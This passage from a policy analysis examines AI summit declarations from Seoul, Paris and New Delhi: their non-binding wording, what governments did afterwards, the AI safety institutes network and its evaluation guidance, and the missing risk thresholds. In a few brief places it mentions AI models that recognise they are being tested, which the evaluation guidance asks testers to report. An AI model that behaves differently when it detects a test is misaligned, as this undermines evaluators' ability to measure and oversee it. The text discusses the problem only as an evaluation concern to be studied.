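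France offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same president was host in February 2025 and November 2026. Far fewer governments signed the later text, which has much more content. But France had also chosen a narrower subject and invited companies to sign, and there had been nearly two more years of progress and incidents in AI. In the same week as the later text, dozens of countries signed another French declaration, on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). France could evidently still get many governments to sign when the subject was less divisive. The United Arab Emirates signed the children's declaration and had signed the Call for Control, but it was not on the Dutch list for the Paris Declaration.

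The effect of adding signatories seems to depend on which governments they are. Adding Iceland to a declaration about frontier models is unlikely to require cutting a sentence, because Iceland has no large AI developer to protect. Adding the United States or China could require cutting several, since they would have to apply the rules to their own companies. Neither country joined either of the 2026 coalition texts. The wording of those texts could be stronger partly because the governments it would have affected most were absent.

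Contrary to the usual argument, Max Tegmark, who runs the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, told Davies that the Paris statement's "weakness led countries not to sign". His institute had urged governments to refuse. Britain's explanation supports his view, but the reported American objections do not, because the United States wanted less in the text. Britain also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which weakens Tegmark's argument because that text was no stronger on safety.

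Defenders of broad texts can reply that the main purpose of these texts is to keep rivals in the same process. The New Delhi list includes several pairs of rivals, such as the United States and China, and few other documents about AI are likely to have so many. The soft text also made it easy for the United States to resume signing a year after it had refused in Paris. If the hosts had insisted on stronger language, the United States might have refused again, and the habit of signing together would have been harder to restore. Even RUSI, in a commentary very critical of the Paris summit, praises Britain and France for bringing the United States and China to their discussions and hopes that others can build on this.

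Two governments can endorse the same declaration without having negotiated with each other, and the New Delhi text does not require China and the United States to do anything together. The people who run a process that produces only general statements can also lose interest in it. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, so that governments could concentrate on work already under way elsewhere. Long lists of signatories will not keep the summits going if participants stop finding them worthwhile.

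Ó hÉigeartaigh's own proposal, in a commentary for RUSI, was to move security risks from the summits to separate channels, with technical experts closely involved. The reasoning was that trying to cover AI's benefits, extreme risks and social harms together would produce "watered down outputs", while a narrow focus on the most advanced models should make American support easier to win. The Paris Declaration of 2026 partly tested this. It had a narrow focus and firmer content, and it won back Britain but not the United States. This suggests that the breadth of the earlier texts was not Washington's only objection, but it does not refute the proposal, which was more about working cooperation between experts than about public declarations.

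### What a refusal costs

Governments face no penalty for declining to sign a political statement, and the United States has lost little by declining. It sent a delegation to the next summit, where Kratsios addressed the assembled governments, and its AI institute continued to convene the international network of such institutes. In November 2026, Bessent could join Macron's discussion without signing the result. Britain also returned to the list of signatories in New Delhi.

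Refusing to sign can do a government some political harm. CSIS observed that the news from Paris was mostly about the two governments that had not signed. This embarrassed Britain, because it had started the summit series 15 months earlier. The Trump administration probably welcomed the attention, since refusing showed voters and other governments that it meant what Vance had said. A small country attracts little attention by not signing, but it may disappoint a host whose aid, investment or diplomatic support it needs.

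A refusal can do more harm to the other signatories. Without the United States, a group of governments cannot require that models developed there be tested before release, however firmly its members agree that the tests are necessary. The sponsors of a coalition text then have to look for another route. France went directly to American companies, while Norway and Finland addressed part of their Call to the UN, where the absent powers are members. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the Call, though Finland is not a neutral judge of its own initiative.

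A scientist's refusal to join an expert agenda is less visible than a government's refusal to sign a summit statement. The public knows that the United States could have signed, but the organisers of the Singapore Consensus did not publish a list of the people who turned them down, so the public cannot distinguish a researcher who refused from one who was busy or was never invited. No spokesperson has to explain the absence, and the research problems in the document remain just as useful to a laboratory that wants to work on them.

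A scientist who declines to contribute to a research agenda loses a chance to influence it, and perhaps some contact with the officials and funders who read it, but remains free to criticise the whole document without having to explain being listed as a contributor. One absence does little harm to the claim of expert consensus. If many researchers with the same objection stayed away, the remaining contributors would agree more easily and the document would make the field look more unanimous than it was. Readers would be less likely to notice these absences than a government's refusal to sign a summit statement.

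## What does a signature commit a government to?

A government that signs a summit statement makes a political commitment but takes on no legal duty. If it then does nothing, no court can order it to act, and the other signatories have no legal claim against it. The verbs in the text determine how much it has promised, and in most summit statements they leave the government a great deal of freedom.

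### Treaties and political commitments

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) takes this definition from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. International law requires states to observe the treaties they join and limits how they can withdraw. If one state breaks a treaty, the others can claim reparations or take countermeasures. None of these rules apply to a political commitment.

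Whether a document is legally binding depends mainly on whether the governments intended it to be, and its title does not settle the question. Governments sometimes disagree about what they intended. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s, the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, but its partners Australia, Britain and Canada did not.

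Foreign ministries try to prevent such disputes by telling officials which words to use. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), pairs treaty words with substitutes for non-binding texts. "Shall" becomes "will", "agree" becomes "mutually decide", and "parties" become "participants". At a workshop in Vienna, the British treaty lawyer Jeremy Hill presented a similar list that also replaces "obligations" with "commitments" (*‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, 2024). Signatories of a summit statement who write of their "commitments" are therefore using a word that British lawyers recommend for texts without legal force.

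American practice differs on the word "will". According to the US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, a promise that uses "will" may still be legally binding, so officials should prefer "should", "intend to" or "expect to". "Intend" is therefore the safest choice for a text that American, Australian and British lawyers must all clear. The Seoul Statement of Intent uses a form of "intend" in three of its five main clauses and never uses "will".

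Leaders do not always follow this advice. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 800 joint statements from the White House and the State Department, and found "will" in 84% of them and "agreement" in 46%. A single word is therefore only a clue to whether a statement is binding, and so is precision. Under the American regulations in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague to be a binding agreement. But intention matters more, and some equally general promises in the UN Charter are binding because the states meant them to be.

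The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is trying to clarify the distinction between binding and non-binding texts. In June 2026 its drafting committee recommended five draft conclusions to the full Commission. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) explains on the committee's behalf that an express statement that a text is not binding will "normally" be enough evidence of what the participants intended. Without such a statement, lawyers have to weigh all the evidence together. At a later session, the committee will discuss which signs should count.

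The United States asked the Commission to stop calling its topic "non-legally binding international agreements", because governments rely on the word "agreement" to mark a text as binding. The committee kept the phrase and added a paragraph explaining that governments can go on using the word in their own way.

The Seoul statement does not mention its legal status, but it is easy to classify as non-binding. It does not use "shall" or "agree" and has no provisions on entry into force or disputes, and its title refers only to intent.

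### The verbs of the Seoul statement

The table goes through the Seoul text, as published by the UK government, and shows what each clause allows a government not to do.

| Clause | Wording | What a government can leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | "acknowledge the need", "recognise the role" | Everything, since the clause expresses an opinion about evidence |
| 2.2 | "affirm our intention to leverage and promote", "where appropriate" | It can decide that using the shared scientific assessments is not appropriate for a given policy |
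| 2.3 | "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering", "endeavouring to promote" | It can keep test methods that nobody else can use |
| 2.4 | "may include" | It can skip every item on the list |
| 2.5 | "intend to coordinate" | It can set its own priorities if coordination proves difficult |
| 3 | "articulate our shared ambition", "look forward to" | It can stay out of the planned network |

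A government that affirms an intention is reporting what it intends when it signs, so changing its mind a year later doesn't make the statement false. The word "endeavouring" commits it to an attempt but not to a result, and one unproductive meeting might count as an attempt. The phrase "where appropriate", used at Bletchley, lets each government decide for itself what is appropriate.

Clause 2.3 has the most layers of qualification. The governments expressed an intent to take steps toward a common understanding, and gave trying to promote compatibility between their test methods as an example of such a step. They did not promise that the methods would be compatible, or that they would try to make them so.

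The whole list in clause 2.4 is optional, yet two of its seven items are further qualified by the word "appropriate": sharing information about models, and exchanging or jointly creating tests. Both could expose a company's secrets or a finding with security implications, which is probably why somebody wanted the extra protection.

The item on tests could have been a promise that outsiders can check:

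> By 31 March 2025, the AI safety institutes of Britain and Japan will run the same test of cyberattack skills on the same model and publish both sets of results.

This version names who acts, what they do and when. Anyone could have looked for the two sets of results in April 2025. It would also have been harder to sign, because the institutes would have needed staff, access to a model and permission to publish. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency usually prefers non-binding texts because its funding might be cut. A government with the same worry would also want to avoid dates.

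The rewritten clause is still only a political commitment. If the leaders had written that they "shall endeavour to promote interoperability, where appropriate", they would have used the language of a treaty, but it would be hard to say what would count as breaking that commitment. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2017, first printed in 2005) treats as separate questions whether an agreement is binding, how much change it requires, and whether it sets up a body to monitor compliance.

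In national AI policy, too, voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They also describe Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, a statute that relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies.

The New Delhi declaration commits governments to even less than the Seoul text. A government that affirms an intention at least describes its own future conduct, but one that "takes note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, as the signatories do in the copy posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, confirms only that it knows the Charter exists. It could criticise the Charter the next day without contradicting itself. The signatories also describe the Charter as "voluntary and non-binding", so even a government that adopted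 it would have no obligation to follow it.

The signatories "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, which sounds warmer but requires no more of them. They come closest to a promise when they say that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and that they "will work to foster shared understanding", with the qualification "while respecting national sovereignty".

### Why non-binding texts can still matter

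Scholars often call texts like these *soft law*. Bradley and colleagues, citing Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal among others, note that the term usually covers vague wording, shallow obligations and weak enforcement as well as a lack of legal force. The Seoul statement has all these features.

International law has few formal means of enforcement, so states often keep treaties out of self-interest, because they want others to do the same, or to protect their reputations. Those motives apply to political commitments too. Bradley and colleagues therefore argue that non-binding agreements often work much like binding ones.

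Reputation is the weakest of these motives in the Seoul case. A government loses credibility when others can see that it has broken its word, and a clause that only lists things the government "may" do is hard to break. Missing a deadline it had signed up to would embarrass a government much more.

Inside a government, a statement can serve as an instruction. Civil servants tend to carry out what their leaders have announced, "through force of bureaucratic habit", as the lawyer Richard Baxter put it in 1980. They do this most reliably on routine matters that nobody in the government opposes, such as arranging for two institutes to exchange test methods. They are unlikely to continue the work if a minister wants it stopped.

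A non-binding text can also give a new body its mandate. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which Bradley and colleagues call the world's largest regional security organisation, grew out of the Helsinki Accords of 1975 and still rests on non-binding agreements. The ambition in clause 3 of the Seoul statement similarly gave the Network a basis six months before it launched.

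Finally, lawmakers can turn a political commitment into law. National regulators base binding rules for banks on the Basel Accords, which have no legal force. The US Congress passed a law to carry out the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against trade in diamonds that finance conflicts. Two declarations by governments around the Baltic Sea helped lead to a binding environmental convention in 1992.

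Others argue that a promise without legal force is less credible, and that governments know this when they choose one. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that her office prefers binding agreements for sharing information because they put "greater emphasis on the commitment". President George W. Bush proposed a non-binding agreement on reducing weapons, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the Americans were firmly committed. A treaty that has been through a legislature also shows other countries how much support it has at home, which a leader's signature does not.

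Successes such as Basel and Helsinki are also a poor guide to the AI summits, and would lead a reader to expect too much from the Seoul statement. Bradley and colleagues distinguish joint statements, which often read like press releases, from formal non-binding agreements, which may have articles, a starting date and a procedure for disputes. They generally count "statements of intent" as formal agreements because most have such features, but the only one the Seoul statement has is numbered clauses. They write that most joint statements are "not particularly momentous".

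A treaty may not have been an option for the United States. The Senate has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and presidents now rarely ask it to. Bill Clinton's administration submitted about 23 a year, while Joe Biden's had submitted three in total by the end of 2022. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". If that is right, the American officials in Seoul were choosing between a political commitment and no joint text. This is a good reason for the statement to be non-binding, but it does not explain the wording, since the leaders could still have included dates and named institutes.

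### New governments and national legislatures

Unlike a treaty, which normally binds the state whoever governs it, a political commitment does not legally bind even the government that makes it, and a successor is free to drop it. For example, Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, told the Senate in 1919 that a 1917 understanding with Japan about China simply declared American policy for as long as the president and the State Department "want to continue that policy".

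Some commitments last longer than the governments that made them. When he was secretary of war, William Howard Taft described an arrangement over the cities at the ends of the Panama Canal as "revocable at will", but later administrations kept to it, presumably because they found it useful. But a new government that dislikes a commitment can abandon it more easily than the government that signed it could, because it can blame its predecessor and lose less credibility.

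The Seoul statement contains no procedure for withdrawing, and a government does not need one to change its policy. The Trump administration could drop Biden's AI safety policies without removing the United States from the list of supporters. The list therefore shows only who supported the text in May 2024. The British government's web page for the statement carries a note that the text dates from the Sunak government of 2022 to 2024.

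Legislatures have little say over political commitments. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that the British government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and that the Commons can delay it. This rule does not cover political commitments, and British guidance recognises no category between the two. Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022) records a peer quoting the words "There is no hybrid" from that guidance in the House of Lords.

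In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, but not non-binding ones. Congress changed the law in December 2022. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress any finished non-binding text that is likely to significantly affect American foreign policy, and in most cases to publish it. Officials consider, for example, whether the text announces an important new policy, costs money or would require a change in American law. Texts made under the authority of the military or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

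Most AI summit statements would probably not have to be reported to Congress. The regulations exempt most texts from the regular work of groups such as the G20, if they are published within 30 days, and most public summaries of meetings between senior officials. The AI summits have no permanent organisation, so they do not fit the first exception perfectly, but their hosts publish the declarations within days. The chair or the senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee can still bring a text under the law by writing to the secretary of state about it. In every case Congress receives the text after the government has signed it, and its consent is not required.

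### What an expert agenda commits governments to

An expert agenda does not commit any government, even politically. The International Law Commission's draft definition covers written agreements between states or international organisations. It includes those made by ministries, agencies and cities, but the drafting committee deliberately left out private bodies. The Singapore Consensus is not an agreement between states. It describes research that somebody should do, but no contributor promised to do it or pay for it.

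Singapore's role as host does not change this. Its government supported the meeting by providing a venue and a secretariat, but it can still disagree with any paragraph of the resulting agenda. If a minister had announced research funding at the conference, that would have been a commitment, but only by Singapore and separate from the agenda. At most, the government might face awkward questions if it ignored problems that its guests had called urgent.

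The officials who contributed did not commit their governments either, because an official cannot bind a state by helping to write a list of research problems. This applies to both the first edition and the 2026 edition, whether or not the edition says that officials contributed in an individual capacity.

A government could still come to owe something because of an expert agenda, by one of several routes:

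- A research ministry could copy a problem from the agenda into a funding call. Once it signed a grant contract, it would normally owe the money under national law, and the laboratory would owe the work.
- A safety institute could put a topic in its work plan. Its staff would then have to work on the topic, but the institute's director or a minister could change the plan.
- A standards body could turn the scientists' advice on testing into a technical standard. Companies could ignore the standard until a law required it or, as Prabhakar and colleagues note of procurement rules, the state made it a condition of selling to public bodies.
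- Governments could cite the agenda in a negotiated text. The verb would then matter as much as it does for any other promise, since they could "take note of" the agenda or promise to fund part of it.

Each route requires a government or another body to make its own decision, and that body can choose which parts to adopt. The Seoul leaders kept the same freedom when they cited another expert text, the International AI Safety Report, in clause 2.2. A citation can also have much more force. The UN Security Council incorporated the Iran nuclear deal into a resolution that ended international sanctions, although the United States considered the deal itself non-binding.

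Much of an expert agenda would be hard to turn into any kind of obligation because it consists of unsolved problems. A government cannot sensibly promise that scientists will find a way to stop models from recognising tests, but it can promise to pay a certain number of researchers to work on the problem, give them access to a model and publish what they find by a certain date.

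## What did governments do after each text?

The clearest result of any summit text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members launched six months after leaders in Seoul said they aimed to build such a network. The clearest broken promise also comes from Seoul, where ministers aimed to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit but did not. Most other cases are harder to judge, because governments may have acted for reasons other than the text they signed.

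A text deserves strong credit for a government action if the officials involved cited the text and had not planned the action beforehand. The credit is moderate if they cited the text but were already working toward the action, and weak if the only evidence is the timing.

### The launch of the Network

Officials from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They wrote in its *Mission statement* (2024) that they were "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent.

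Most of the institutes came before the Seoul text. The table shows the status of each member's institute when leaders agreed that text. It draws on Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

| Member | Position on 21 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Britain | Institute announced in November 2023, with about £100 million |
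| United States | Institute announced in November 2023, with $10 million |
| Japan | Institute founded in February 2024 |
| EU | AI Office launched in early 2024, with €46.5 million to set it up |
| Singapore | Existing research centre, newly designated as the country's institute |
| Canada | C$50 million announced in April 2024, institute still planned |
| South Korea | No institute, but announced one at the summit |
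| France | No institute, but two research bodies announced a testing programme that month |
| Australia | No institute |
| Kenya | No institute |

Half of the members therefore had an institute before the Seoul text existed. Araujo and colleagues trace the institute model to a British taskforce of April 2023, and write that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese institutes. Bletchley did more than Seoul to bring these institutes about, though mainly by giving governments an occasion to announce something.

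Some of the institutes had also begun to work together. In April 2024 the American institute signed an agreement with the British one and opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office. The institutes would probably have made more bilateral agreements even without Seoul, but the Seoul text gave them a reason to form a group.

Germany and Italy signed the text in Seoul but are not members in their own names, while Kenya joined without having signed. CSIS had counted both European countries as potential members until the US government announced the final list in September 2024.

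The Seoul statement thus deserves much of the credit for the Network but little for most of the institutes in it. The Network's members promised little more in San Francisco than their leaders had in Seoul. They planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

### Money and joint tests

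The Network also announced more than $11 million for research on *synthetic content*, meaning images, sound and text generated by AI, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024). The members were worried about fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. They had outlined a joint research agenda on how well current methods of labelling AI content survive tampering, what new methods might work, and how developers can stop models from producing harmful content. This was the first time they had defined priorities together, as their leaders had said in Seoul that they would.

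South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia's science agency about $1.4 million a year, and the American aid agency USAID $3.8 million. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and an industry-backed fund together promised another $4.25 million. The pledges total $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money.

NIST announced the pledges and the research agenda on the same day, although it describes the pledges as a response to the agenda. The donors had therefore either seen the agenda in advance or were relabelling money they already meant to spend. The Australian agency "is investing" its share, which suggests the money was already in its budget. The American share was for safe AI in developing countries generally, and research on synthetic content was only one of its purposes. It is also the share least likely to have been spent in full,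 because the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. The Seoul text deserves moderate credit at best, and that credit is for pledges rather than grants to laboratories.

The joint tests are better evidence. The Seoul leaders had said their institutes "may" create tests together, and the Network ran three joint exercises within eight months of its launch. In the pilot, which was finished before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and *closed-domain hallucinations*, which are false statements about a text the model has been given. They found that small differences in method can change the results. The finding is modest, but it is the problem the leaders had in mind when they wrote of making test methods compatible.

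The next exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The department lists nine of the ten members as participants, all but the United States. It gives no reason for the absence of the United States, which had just changed its administration.

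In July 2025 the Network published a third testing exercise, on AI agents, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that tested the agents' cybersecurity skills (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Two institutes could have arranged such a test without a summit, but Kenya, Japan and the European Commission seem less likely to have tested the same models without the Network. The Seoul text therefore deserves fairly strong credit for the exercise.

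### A new name and narrower work

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the coordinator, but Brookings still called the American institute the convener in March 2026, possibly because it had been the Network's first chair and had hosted the San Diego meeting.

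The Trump administration stayed in the Network, which had the same ten members in July 2026 as in November 2024. But NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, a purpose that does not appear in the mission statement.

In 2026, the members have worked on how to run tests properly. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February, listed eight points on which they agreed and five they had left open. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what they are testing before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled whether a test should begin with a *risk model*, an account of how the ability being measured could lead to harm in the real world.

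They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had by then published papers on three of the five open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of only the underlying models, Canada about what testers should publish, and France about what to test first when money is short.

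The guidance from NAAIMES (the Network's new initials), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run ready-made tests that a computer can mark. Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model to get its best performance, but the score will be too high if they do this on the same questions they use for the reported result. The members therefore suggest setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, using 70 to 80% of the rest for adjustments, and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. They also advise evaluators to keep full records and report any sign that the model detected it was being tested.

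The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon will therefore need other documents. The guidance covers agents only briefly, but the members plan to pay particular attention to them in their next guidance. The members relied heavily on a draft by NIST, so some of the advice would have existed without them. Their contribution was to get ten governments' institutes to support it, 26 months after the leaders announced their ambition.

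### The missing thresholds

A *risk threshold* is the level above which a risk is too severe to accept without further safeguards. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify such thresholds for frontier AI and define the abilities that could cause a model to cross them. Their statement, as quoted in Transformer, expressed "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this sound firmer, with countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

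Even in the weaker version, the ministers named a product and a date, which is rare in a summit text and makes the promise easy to check.

Some preparation took place in November 2024, when an OECD expert group heard a presentation on a survey about thresholds for advanced AI, according to its meeting summary (OECD, 2025). But the statement that governments adopted in Paris three months later contained nothing on thresholds, not even a plan to develop them later. A month after that, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called on the summit's participants and the safety institutes to provide the thresholds that ministers had promised.

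They had still not done so nearly a year after the deadline. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, and called governments' existing ones "vague or high-level". The EU's AI Act does set a precise threshold, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but this measures the size of a training run and is only a weak guide to how severe the risk is. The EU had also agreed the law in December 2023, before the Seoul summit.

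The Network's July 2026 guidance sets no thresholds. A threshold is a rule for interpreting test results, and the Network's members put interpretation outside the guidance's scope.

Companies did better with a similar promise. The 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had to publish their own thresholds before the Paris summit. After the deadline, a civil society group's Seoul Commitment Tracker showed that six had met the commitment, four had partly met it and six had fallen short (cited in ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). That is a mediocre result, but each company had to produce its own document and could not blame the others if it failed to.

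Company thresholds do not replace shared ones, because each company sets its own differently. Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Magic, a small developer, sets one of its limits at the point where a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws. Microsoft's lower limit is "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill, which it does not quantify. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold for it. One company could therefore release a model that another would consider too dangerous, which the ministers' thresholds were meant to prevent.

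*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) describes three developments that followed the Seoul texts: company frameworks, research on how to set thresholds, and an international campaign for "red lines" that AI developers must not cross.

The difficulty of the science partly excuses governments. Bengio and colleagues still listed practical thresholds as an open research problem in July 2026. But the ministers had promised only proposals for thresholds, and they could have published an incomplete draft. A better explanation is that nobody was responsible for delivering them. South Korea and Britain had obtained the promise, but France, the next host, had other priorities and no duty to fulfil it.

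In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) see this as a general weakness of the summits, whose hosts choose the agenda and whose secretariat is improvised each time. They think this limits the summits' effect on policy and propose a more durable secretariat.

### After Paris and New Delhi

In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance, one of the things the Paris signatories had said they would do. The Paris statement deserves little credit for this, because the dialogue came from the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and would almost certainly have happened without the French summit.

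The New Delhi declaration is ten months old and contains little that an observer can check. Most of its verbs are like "take note", and *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* criticises it for having no mechanism to track whether governments carry out its voluntary commitments. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains firmer promises but is too recent to judge.

### Traces of the Singapore Consensus

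There is little public evidence that governments have acted on the Singapore Consensus. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore officials suggested in 2025 that governments could use it as a research roadmap, a common language for collaboration, and a way to involve more universities in safety research. They did not name a government that had done any of this. The 2026 edition of the Consensus says the second conference was held "to drive investment by private and public actors", but its executive summary mentions no investment that followed the first.

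The Network's list of agreed principles from February 2026 does not mention the Consensus, even though Singapore belongs to the Network and staff from several members contributed to both editions of the Consensus. The main sections of the Network's July guidance do not mention it either. They refer repeatedly to NIST and the British institute, and to a testing guide from Singapore's IMDA.

The Consensus could have influenced governments without being cited. Contributors to the 2026 edition include staff of the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office, an official from India's IT ministry, and two people from a research academy under China's industry ministry. They may have taken ideas home, but this would be difficult to prove. Even if a national research plan used the same categories as the Consensus, the ministry that wrote it could have found them in the earlier agendas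 from which the Consensus took them. Similarly, the Network's guidance and the Consensus both warn about models that recognise tests, but by 2026 everybody who tested frontier models knew about that problem.

The clearest government action so far is Singapore's decision to host the researchers again. This shows that Singapore thought the work worth continuing, but it is not evidence that any government has funded the research or changed a policy. A funding call that quoted the Consensus and supported a topic that a ministry had not funded before would be much better evidence of its influence.

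### Do governments keep summit promises?

Nobody has scored compliance with the AI summits' declarations the way the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto does for the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. The research group's analysts have published yearly reports since 1996. For the latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), they chose 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025 and searched public sources for what each member had done about them by 1 June 2026.

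They gave each of the seven countries and the EU a score of +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They then averaged the scores and converted them to percentages:

> percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The average score for all 20 commitments was +0.61, or 80%. Of the 160 individual scores, 106 (66%) were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure. The 80% average is higher than the share of full compliance because partial compliance, scored as 0, counts as 50%.

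Two of the commitments were about AI. Leaders promised to support its use by small and medium-sized companies, and to use it for energy systems and supply chains. Each commitment scored 88%, with six members complying fully and two partially. The United States and Japan complied partially with the commitment on small and medium-sized companies, and Britain and Japan with the one on energy.

Earlier results look even better, but analysts had assessed only four AI commitments by 2025, out of more than a hundred on AI and quantum technology. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) gives an average of 92% for AI commitments since 2018, against 78% for all subjects, and concludes that what G7 leaders promise, "their governments then do back home". One of the four, a 2019 commitment to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100%, though it is hard to see how a government could have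 failed to meet it. For the broader category of digital commitments, *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the 2026 summit, gives an average of 74% over 22 assessments, slightly below the figure for all subjects.

A high score is weak evidence that a summit changed anything, because governments tend to promise what they already plan to do. The commitment on small companies, for example, begins with the word "sustain". Suppose a government approves a budget for AI training in April, signs the commitment in June and spends the money in the autumn. It has kept its promise in full, but it would have spent the same money even without the summit.

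The scores for the other commitments fit this explanation. Four received 100%. In these, leaders had promised to promote investment in quantum technology, take actions that support biodiversity, enhance border management, and "continue to work" with poorer countries on infrastructure. Most governments do something in each of these areas every year. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which required governments to produce something new. One exception to the pattern was a very vague promise to foster a "common understanding" of how states persecute their critics abroad, which scored only 56%. But Dobson, in *G7 France*, found something similar for commitments on development, where high compliance came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control".

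A public promise to continue a programme may make it harder for a government to cut when money is short, but the scores cannot be used to measure how often that happens. They are more useful for identifying clear failures. If analysts had scored the Seoul ministers on thresholds in February 2025, most would presumably have received −1, or 0 if they had at least supported the OECD's work.

The AI summits may get a similar record. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments made at all four summits. In July it announced a "Global AI Progress Hub", which will begin to follow actions that come out of summits and will open to the public in spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations will document their own actions there, so a separate yearly report is to provide an independent assessment. To show that a summit text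 made a difference, the assessors would also need to know what each government had already planned and funded when it signed.

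## Can scientists write a text that governments also endorse?

Scientists can write such a text, and climate scientists have done so for more than 30 years through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI has two newer arrangements, the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the UN. All three exist to assess evidence, and none has yet produced a list of research that governments promise to support. They differ most in what a government can do when it objects to a sentence.

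| | Climate summaries for policymakers | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Scientists | Scientists | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| What a government can do to a sentence | Hold it up until the authors find better wording, or agree with other governments to delete it | Comment on it | Tell the panel's co-chairs what it thinks |
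| Who has the last word | Governments and authors together | The authors | The panel |
| What governments endorse | Every line | The report as a whole, if they wish | The list of members, not the findings |

### How governments approve a climate summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 governments that asks scientists to assess the published research on climate change. Its full reports are very long, so each comes with a *summary for policymakers*. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), governments "accept" a full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line, but they "approve" the summary line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.

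De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the approval sessions, which usually last a week. The authors sit on a podium, and any delegation can ask for a change to a sentence. The authors then defend the sentence or suggest new wording. If some delegations are still unhappy, they continue the discussion with the authors at the back of the room or in a separate meeting, and this can take days. The sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak.

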